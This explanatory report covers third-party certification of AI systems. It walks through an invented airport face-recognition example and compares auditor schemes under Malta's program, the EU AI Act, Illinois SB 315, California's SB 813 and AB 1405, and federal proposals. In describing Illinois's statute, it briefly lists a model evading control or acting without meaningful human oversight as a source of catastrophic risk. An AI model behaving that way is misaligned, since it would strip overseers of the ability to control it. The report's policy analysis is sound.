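# Certifying AI systems through approved third-party auditors: what it requires, what control the regulator loses, and when it can replace direct audit

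## What does it mean to certify an AI system through an approved auditor?

In third-party certification, private auditors rather than government staff check whether a product or an organization follows a set of rules. A public authority approves the auditors, a company hires one to examine its product, and the product receives a certificate if it passes. American regulators use this method for products including imported food, children's products, medical devices and mobile phones, according to *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), a recommendation by ACUS, the US federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. Lawmakers have begun to apply the method to AI. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor signed laws in September 2026 that create a framework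 for "independent verification organizations" and a state registry of AI auditors.

### Audit, evaluation, certification, accreditation

People use the words "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but they mean different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterizes an AI system or the organization behind it, such as counting how often a face-recognition system confuses two people. The resulting error rate does not by itself determine whether the system passes. In an audit, the auditor gathers evidence and compares it with requirements that someone has set beforehand. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two international standards organizations publish for this field, is explicit that the requirements come first, because an auditor who does not yet know them cannot know what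 information to collect.

Certification is the formal statement that the requirements were met. ISO/IEC reserve the word for statements by a third party and use "declaration" for a company's statement about itself. American usage is less consistent, and ACUS mentions "first-party certification" as a name for self-assessment. A certificate conveys assurance but, according to ISO/IEC, is not in itself a legal guarantee.

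To accredit an auditor, an accreditation body examines the organization and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent at a defined kind of work. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) distinguishes accreditation from credentials, which individuals hold, as a chartered accountant does. The distinction matters because a firm with sound procedures can still assign an unqualified person to an audit. Accreditation for one kind of audit also doesn't carry over to another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 specifies who may audit and certify AI *management systems*. A firm that meets this standard has shown that it can examine how a company organizes its AI work, which is a different skill from measuring the error rate of a particular product.

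Audits also differ by who performs them. A face-recognition company that tests its own product performs a first-party audit. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the audit is still first-party if a consultant does it under the company's control. An airport that tests the product before buying it performs a second-party audit. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of the company and its customers. Sources classify regulators differently. ISO/IEC list them among the second parties because they represent the people who use the product, whereas *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit. A separate term, direct regulatory audit, is clearer for an examination that the regulator's own staff carry out under its legal powers.

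*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that work labeled as AI auditing often lacks conditions that aerospace certification requires, including independent oversight. In aerospace, the auditor must be independent and external, the process must be traceable and follow a standard, and tests must be at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft.

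### One system through the whole chain

Corvane, an invented company, sells a face-recognition system for airport gates. The system compares a passenger's face with their passport photo, and its most worrying error is a false match, in which it accepts one person as another.

A legislature requires such systems to be certified before sale and puts a regulator in charge. The regulator, probably with help from a standards organization, has to turn a general demand ("accurate for everyone") into something an auditor can test. Suppose it decides that, in each of eight demographic groups, the system may falsely match no more than 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people.

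Approving an auditor, such as a laboratory that tests face recognition, involves two decisions. An accreditation body, which ACUS notes may be private or governmental, examines the laboratory and decides whether it is competent to do the testing. The regulator then decides whether to admit the laboratory to the scheme, and it can set conditions beyond accreditation. In some schemes, one authority makes both decisions.

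Corvane, the company being audited, picks a laboratory from the approved list, negotiates a contract and pays for the audit. ACUS describes this as the general pattern in American programs. A regulator can instead appoint the auditor itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a separate type of arrangement because the auditor then has less reason to please the company.

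**The evidence.** The laboratory runs the system on photographs that Corvane has never seen. If a test of *n* independent pairs produces no false matches, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. The rule's limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 error-free comparisons in each group, or 2.4 million in all. The laboratory should also test the product as airports will use it, with the real cameras and matching threshold. Such full-system checks are uncommon. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that about 57 percent of measures for responsible AI target the model alone and only 3 percent target the full system. The laboratory chooses what to sample within the scheme's rules, but Corvane decides what else to show it unless the law gives auditors a right of access.

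**The judgment.** Suppose the laboratory finds two false matches in 300,000 comparisons for one group. The observed rate is about 0.7 in 100,000, under the limit, but at the same 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as high as 2.1 in 100,000, well over it. Whether Corvane passes depends on whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound. If the regulator hasn't specified which, the laboratory decides, so even a numerical rule can leave it a good deal of discretion.

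In some schemes the auditor issues the certificate. In others the auditor sends a report to the regulator, which then decides whether to issue one. The certificate covers only a specific version of the software, at a specific threshold, for a specific use, on a specific date. Readers tend to forget these limits. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a civil-liberties organization's test method, while the legal challenges to it concerned where it had obtained its photographs. Faveri and Auld describe a much graver case, in which the auditing firm TÜV India had audited a facility at Rana Plaza, the Bangladeshi factory building whose collapse in 2013 killed 1,134 workers. The code of conduct behind that audit did not cover whether the building was structurally sound.

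**Surveillance** is the ISO/IEC term for repeating parts of the assessment so that the certificate stays valid. It matters more for software than for toys. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. They want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail, and new reviews after a major release or a serious incident. The regulator sets such rules, but they work only if Corvane has a duty to report changes, because Corvane will usually be the first to know about them.

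**Withdrawal.** Two years later, border officers notice that the system is confusing siblings with each other. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the body that issued a certificate is also the one that suspends it temporarily or withdraws it permanently. If the laboratory issued Corvane's certificate, the regulator may have no direct way to cancel it. The regulator would need a separate legal power to take the product off the market, or it would have to act against the laboratory. ACUS calls removing auditors from the program, by suspending or withdrawing their accreditation, a key sanction for breaking its rules. Removal doesn't settle what happens to the other certificates the laboratory has issued, so a scheme's rules should settle this in advance.

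### What the regulator can hand over

Stein and colleagues divide any audit into three tasks: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In the Corvane example, developing the audit means choosing the eight groups, the kind of error and the test photographs. Collecting the evidence means running the comparisons. Judging it means deciding how serious two false matches in 300,000 are. A regulator can delegate any of these tasks and keep the rest. It could write the test, have laboratories run it, and judge the results itself. It could also let laboratories devise and run their own tests, and only judge the results.

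Industries divide the tasks very differently. Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three tasks. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Public involvement tended to be greater where possible harm to outsiders was severe, risks were poorly understood, verification was costly and the information was sensitive. The study describes who does each task but does not measure which division works best.

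Designing the audit is the easiest of these tasks to overlook, and a mistake in the design undermines the later steps. For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face-recognition systems. According to Raji and colleagues, it did not measure differences between demographic groups until outside researchers drew attention to them in the *Gender Shades* audit. Its tests had therefore missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified. Collecting more data or judging it more strictly would not have helped, because the tests were not designed to compare groups. The example is also a reason not to assume that a public body will design the better test.

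ACUS observes that agencies generally cannot or do not hand over their regulatory authority. They authorize outsiders to do technical work and rely on it in their own enforcement, but they remain responsible for whether the regulation achieves its purpose. It is harder to determine how much control they keep in practice.

### Direct audit, third-party audit, or both

There are three basic arrangements. The first is direct audit only, in which the regulator's staff examine Corvane's system and decide whether it passes. Corvane has no say in who examines it, and a queue forms if there are more systems than the inspectors can handle.

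When a regulator relies only on third-party audits, approved laboratories examine AI systems instead of the regulator. The regulator still supervises the laboratories, which includes admitting them, reading their reports and removing bad ones, but its staff may never examine a face-recognition system themselves.

When a regulator uses both direct and third-party audits, the third-party audits complement its own. It might re-audit a sample of certified systems, or buy products off the shelf and test them, which ACUS suggests as one form of oversight. It might also divide the work by subject. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave much of the auditing of company governance to private firms under public oversight.

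Some schemes are hard to classify. ACUS discusses programs in which each company may choose between an outside auditor and the agency. The agency keeps its inspectors, but for any company that chooses the outside auditor, the third-party audit replaces the direct one. Certification can also precede legislation. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* presents a pilot in the financial industry as an interim solution, meant to complement later legislation.

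### Why regulators delegate, and why critics object

Regulators usually delegate audits because they have too much to audit themselves. ACUS points to agencies that must oversee more and more companies and products without a matching growth in resources, and Stein and colleagues say radio devices are too numerous and varied for a public body to audit each one. Outside auditors may also check more often, and they can work in countries where the regulator has no staff. For AI, expertise and speed are important reasons too. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to build and keep large enough specialist teams, or to adapt as quickly as the technology changes, while private auditors can pay higher salaries. Some of these researchers work at organizations that assess AI systems, such as METR, so they have a stake in whether audits are delegated. They acknowledge that government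 institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed, which suggests that governments are limited more by scale than by ability. Some of the savings come from shifting costs to companies, which pay the auditors, and ACUS expects this to trouble small businesses most. The regulator also has to pay for overseeing the scheme.

Critics object most to how auditors are chosen and paid. Raji and colleagues warn of auditors who depend on the company they examine, standards so vague that a certificate becomes "cheap talk", and nondisclosure agreements that let a company conceal what the auditor found. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats firms that act as both auditors and consultants as a serious conflict of interest. Competition may make these problems worse, since rivalry between auditors can drive down audit quality, as Faveri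 and Auld note. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditing but consider a purely private system inadequate. They cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built assessment system might even protect AI companies more than people. For example, Brundage and colleagues count evidence for a legal defense among the benefits of a rigorous audit, but a company could try to use a certificate from a lenient audit for the same purpose.

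## Which AI schemes use approved auditors, and what does each leave to the regulator?

In the Corvane example, the audit is compulsory, the state approves the auditor, and the company needs a certificate before it can sell. Few AI laws combine all three. The EU's AI Act does so for a narrow group of products. Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers but has no procedure for approving the auditors. California will approve auditors but does not require any company to hire one. Two proposals in the US Congress would make audits compulsory and license some or all of the auditors, but neither appears to make a model's release depend on the result. Malta tried a voluntary program before any of these.

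| Scheme | Is the audit mandatory? | Who approves and who pays the auditor? | What does the auditor examine? | What does the regulator see? | What does a favorable result do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta's technology certification | No | A public authority registers auditors; the applicant pays | A technology, against the authority's control objectives | The auditor's report | The authority can issue a certificate, which is not a condition of sale |
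| EU AI Act, outside assessment | Yes, for AI in some regulated products and for some biometric systems | A member state designates the auditor; the provider chooses and pays | Quality management, technical documentation and, if needed, the system itself | Which certificates auditors issue, refuse or withdraw; documentation and data on request | The provider may sell in the EU, but authorities can still order a recall |
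| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody approves; the developer chooses and pays | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework and other duties | The report, with the developer's redactions | Nothing that the statute specifies |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | A state agency designates or registers auditors; the audited company usually pays | AI risks, or controls needed to comply with state law | Information about the auditors, not routine audit results | A court can consider the audit as evidence |
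| Federal draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year, for developers with revenue above $500 million | A federal center licenses auditors; the developer retains one | Compliance, and whether the safety framework is adequate | The auditor's reports | No stated protection for the developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes, with more for the biggest developers | A Commerce Department official licenses auditors for the biggest developers, which retain them | Compliance and, for the biggest developers, adequacy | Incident and risk reports from developers, among other things | No stated protection for the developer |

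### Malta's early program

Malta created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority in 2018 to regulate new technologies. The government was mainly interested in blockchain companies at the time, and the Authority later opened its certification program to AI. A company that wanted a certificate hired a systems auditor from the Authority's register. The auditor examined the technology against the Authority's control objectives and reported the findings, and the Authority then decided whether to certify.

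In Stein and colleagues' terms, Malta's regulator designed the audit and made the final judgment, but delegated the collection of evidence. It also controlled the certificates, so it could withdraw one without going through the auditor. But certification was voluntary, so a company could avoid being examined by not applying.

### The European Union's notified bodies

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires every "high-risk" AI system to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. In most cases the company that makes the system, the "provider", carries out this assessment itself.

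Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets out which AI systems need an outside auditor. A provider of software for hiring, grading exams, scoring credit or running critical infrastructure checks its own quality management and technical documentation without one, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. The European Commission has the power to require an outside auditor for these uses later. If AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, as many medical devices do, the organization that assesses the product also checks the AI against the Act.

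A separate rule covers biometric systems, which include those used for remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive characteristics. A provider may assess such a system itself if it has fully applied either harmonized standards, which are European technical standards that create a presumption of compliance, or substitute specifications from the Commission. If no such standard exists, or the provider has followed only part of one, it must use a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated to carry out these assessments. The provider chooses and pays the notified body. Outside audits of biometric systems may become less common as standards appear, because providers that fully apply them can assess their own systems.

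Corvane's airport gate would probably not need outside assessment. The Act's biometric category excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, and the gate does this by comparing a face with a passport photo. If Corvane adapted the software to pick wanted people out of a crowd, it would be selling remote identification and would need a notified body unless it had applied the standards. If it sold that system to the police or an immigration authority, the outside assessor would instead be a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that oversees products on sale.

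Under Annex VII of the Act, the provider submits its quality management documents and the AI system's technical file to a notified body, which audits the management system and examines the file. The notified body can obtain the training, validation and test data where it needs them. It may demand more evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting the other ways of checking, and it must give reasons. If the AI system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for other high-risk uses. It then audits the provider's quality management periodically, and the provider needs its approval for changes that could affect compliance.

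**National authorities keep considerable powers** under the Act. A notifying authority in each member state designates notified bodies, monitors them and can restrict or withdraw their designation. Notified bodies must tell it which certificates they have issued, refused, suspended or withdrawn. When a notified body loses its designation, its existing certificates can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the certified system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it.

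Market surveillance authorities have separate powers over the products. They can demand a system's documentation and data sets and, under stricter conditions, its source code. They can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, even if it has a certificate, and Article 82 lets them act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. A provider that needs a certificate normally cannot sell without one, but the authorities can let a system onto the market before its assessment is complete for exceptional reasons such as public security.

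Providers do not yet have to follow these procedures. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force. The delay gives member states more time to designate notified bodies, which they have been slow to do.

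Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, do not need a notified body. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can require the developer to provide access. This is close to a direct regulatory audit, since any outside experts work for the regulator. American lawmakers have mostly chosen to have the same developers hire their own auditors.

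### Illinois: mandatory audits without approved auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the third state law to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first of the three to require an independent audit. New York City already required bias audits of hiring software, but those audits cover individual tools, not the developers of the most powerful models.

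SB 315 requires each "large frontier developer" to retain an auditor annually, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Illinois does not accredit, license or register these auditors. The developer chooses a firm, which must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. No official checks these conditions before the audit starts, but the report must name the personnel involved and disclose any conflicts of interest, so readers can look for problems afterwards. Latham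 & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that the conditions will sharply limit the number of eligible auditors at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

The audit covers only compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading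 control.

The developer sets the threshold at which a capability becomes dangerous and chooses which mitigations to apply. An auditor can find that the developer broke its own rules, or that nobody senior was responsible for enforcing them, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the rules are strict enough. A developer that carefully follows a lax framework could therefore get a better report than one that sometimes breaches a demanding framework.

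The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises or forbidding notes and copies. These rules may protect secrets, but they could also make the auditor's reasoning harder to check later.

Published accounts differ on whether Illinois officials can read the full audit report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis from just before the signing, says the Illinois attorney general and emergency management agency have access to audit reports and does not mention redactions. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

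The statute supports DLA Piper's reading. The developer must send both offices a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report and, on request, give them access to the report "with redactions". The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

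A later clause exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the two offices from public-records requests, but it does not entitle them to a copy. They may have other ways to get one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward, and the Act leaves rights under existing law intact, so the attorney general might be able to obtain the report in a lawsuit, for example.

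Officials receive some information directly from developers. Large developers must send the agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the Act does not give either office the power to test a model or inspect a developer, so the third-party audit does not replace an existing direct audit.

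**Legal effect.** A developer gets no certificate or protection from lawsuits for a favorable report, and an unfavorable one does not stop a model's release. Only the attorney general can enforce the main duties, by suing for civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to comply with the developer's own framework. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. An unfavorable report would probably matter most as evidence and bad publicity, both of which depend on how much the developer has blacked out.

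### California: approved auditors without mandatory audits

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws that deal more with auditors than with AI systems. SB 813 creates a voluntary designation, "independent verification organization" (IVO), as a mark of quality for auditors. AB 1405 creates a registry that auditors must join before doing certain kinds of work.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an entry in a commercial bill-tracking service, gives the bill's final text. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

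The agency will learn rather little about AI systems from this arrangement. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at the companies it assessed. The law explicitly does not require any developer to engage an IVO. The press release *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary and gives January 1 as its effective date.

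Registration under AB 1405 is compulsory but less demanding than accreditation. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any accreditations it holds, the state laws under which it audits, and a description of its procedures and the standards it applies. The law does not require anyone to check the auditor's competence before registration, so registration is much weaker evidence of competence than accreditation.

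Registered auditors must follow rules of conduct. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the client in the past 12 months. The rule on auditors taking jobs with clients was weakened during drafting. An earlier version barred auditors from doing so within 12 months of completing an audit, while the final text only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

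Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the company, and no one is required to send it to the state. The agency can obtain information if it investigates an allegation of misconduct, and auditors must keep their documentation for at least ten years. The agency can also remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. The law delegates this supervision for licensed accountants. They satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and if the agency finds a violation, it notifies the state's accountancy board, which investigates.

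Supervising auditors costs money even when the regulator examines no AI systems. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency estimated an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Under the final version, auditors pay annual registration fees, capped at the reasonable cost of running the scheme.

### How California's certificate lost its legal protection

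SB 813 was originally a much bolder bill. The March 2025 version would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) calls the legal protection that certification offered an "immunity shield". A company sued over personal injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that its product was certified at the time of the injury, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

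Suppose guards injure a traveler after a false match by Corvane's system. Under the March 2025 text, a valid certificate would have been a defense even if Corvane had been careless. A later 2025 version, summarized by Plural (2025), a legislative tracking service, would have created a "rebuttable presumption", meaning the court would have assumed that Corvane had taken reasonable care unless the traveler proved otherwise.

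The enacted law offers neither protection. The fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a court can weigh the audit with the rest of the evidence. This wording applies whether or not the company passed the audit, so a critical audit could presumably help the injured traveler.

The Senate committee's analysis contains a strong argument against the original shield. Liability compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful, and immunity weakens both. The scheme's design made immunity more worrying because the attorney general could not modify a certifier's plan, the bill set no threshold for independence from the AI industry, and certifiers were to audit their own independence. Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that only a handful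 of organizations were likely to qualify. The attorney general could revoke a designation after a certified system caused significant harm, but revocation would not have restored an injured person's claim.

Removing the shield also removed most of a company's reason to volunteer. A developer might still want an IVO's assessment to reassure customers or to have evidence ready for a lawsuit, but both benefits are uncertain.

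The final law also dropped certification. An intermediate version, described in a California Legislature analysis, had IVOs certify AI models and applications. Under the final text, IVOs assess risks, and the law neither defines a certificate nor sets requirements for getting one.

California also won't write the standards itself, although lawmakers planned for it to do so as late as July 2026. The bill at that point would have had a seven-member commission publish minimum compliance standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI standards in fields as different as healthcare, finance and transportation, in comments quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency will identify existing standards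 and convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants also propose their own benchmarks and methods, so California has left auditors to design much of the audit.

The registry may become more important if later laws require audits. According to the same Assembly analysis, several California bills had included an independent audit requirement by July 2026, but none had become law with it intact. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required annual audits with the results going to the attorney general. Two companion chatbot bills that would require annual audits were still before the Legislature that July. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and that the new laws are a first step in building the infrastructure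 for such requirements.

### Federal proposals to license auditors

In June 2026 two members of the US House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would combine mandatory audits with approved auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Department of Commerce, would license IVOs, and every frontier model developer with revenue above $500 million would have to retain one. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the verification would take place twice a year.

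The IVO would have a larger task than an auditor in Illinois. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the IVO would check whether the developer complies with its own framework and whether that framework achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer could not pass just by following lax rules of its own. How strict the audit is would depend on what counts as acceptable, and on whether CAISI or the auditor decides that in practice.

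CAISI would also see more than Illinois officials will. IVOs would report their audits to CAISI, and state attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. CAISI could revoke a license if an IVO lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. On paper, at least, outside audits would supplement CAISI's own work. It would keep evaluating AI systems itself, with an authorized budget of $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and freedom to pay technical experts above normal government salaries.

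The draft's legal shield is for auditors rather than developers, and would make IVOs immune from claims over losses from an AI model they had audited. This could persuade more firms to become auditors, since one missed defect might otherwise bankrupt them. But immunity also gives auditors less reason to be thorough, the same objection that the California Senate committee raised about immunity for developers. The threat of losing their license would have to make up for that.

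Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. It turns one part of the June draft into legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would license IVOs, and fewer companies would need an IVO.

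The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the bill's three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. Only a "very large" developer, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment. The commentary puts roughly five companies in this tier.

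The FRONTIER Act therefore defines "large" differently from Illinois and the June draft. A company with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would need an annual audit under the FRONTIER Act but not under the other two. A company with $2 billion in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would need a licensed IVO under the June draft, but only the annual audit under the FRONTIER Act.

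The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the IVO's job much as the June draft does, including judging whether the developer achieves acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, sees an advantage in relying on private specialists while the Department of Commerce sets the licensing criteria and steps in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

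This would give the regulator an emergency power but little routine control over individual models, and the arrangement needs an office that can tell when an emergency is coming. The critical essay *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions section, although that official would have to write the rules for both safety frameworks and IVO licenses.

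Some in the industry want audits to have a stronger effect. The California Assembly committee quotes a June 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compares frontier models to airplanes. He argues for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. That would bring frontier AI closer to the EU's treatment of certified products, which providers cannot sell unless they pass. It would also favor companies that can afford extensive testing, including Anthropic.

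Other states are considering their own schemes. DLA Piper notes that a new Virginia law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether an IVO framework would be feasible and what it would do. The Assembly analysis quotes an industry group's letter that mentions an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to prevent such a patchwork of state rules. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill would create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, which could displace Illinois's audit duty.

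Illinois's SB 315 provides for a milder outcome, in which federal rules exist alongside the state's. It lets a developer comply by following a federal regime that the state agency has designated, but only if that regime requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. No such federal statute exists yet. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act in early September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its introduction.

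## What must be in place before a regulator can rely on such certificates?

A legislature can create approved auditors and certificates with a single statute, but whether a regulator can learn anything from the certificates depends on six preconditions: a precise criterion, valid tests, access to the evidence, enough competent auditors, a rule for updates, and a regulator able to supervise the auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. It explains that assessing AI is difficult because evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and there is little agreement on the key risks.

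### A criterion that two auditors would apply in the same way

If two competent auditors can look at the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts, a certificate mainly shows which auditor the company hired.

Auditors agree most easily about documents. They will rarely disagree about whether Corvane has a written procedure for investigating false matches, signed by a manager. But a company can have complete paperwork and a dangerous product, and judging the product leaves much more room for disagreement. For example, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis, the June 2026 version of California's SB 813 would have had standards for assessing whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the people it affects. Two careful auditors could weigh these factors differently without either making a mistake.

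The framework in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) is meant to assess both the development process and the quality of the results. It includes an interview protocol, which checks whether each person involved carried out their responsibilities, and a rubric that scores the process and the results separately. A shared rubric should make auditors' judgments easier to compare, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough for a certificate.

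Even a numerical criterion can hide a disagreement. The Assembly committee's analysis cites ProPublica's 2016 investigation, which found that COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, and a tool can satisfy one while failing the other.

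The regulator has to choose the measure auditors will use in advance, because the choice can determine whether a tool passes. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. A tool flags 50 people in group A, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 16 reoffend. Its flags are correct 80 percent of the time in both groups. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not have reoffended, or 20 percent, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5 percent. An auditor who compares the accuracy of flags will pass this tool, while one who compares the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged will fail it.

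A regulator can test whether its criterion is precise enough by having two auditors assess the same evidence on, say, 50 systems without conferring. Brundage and colleagues suggest agreement between auditors as one measure of audit quality. The raw agreement rate can mislead when most systems pass. If each auditor passes 90 percent of systems, they would agree on 82 percent by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 85 percent agreement is only slightly better than chance. A standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

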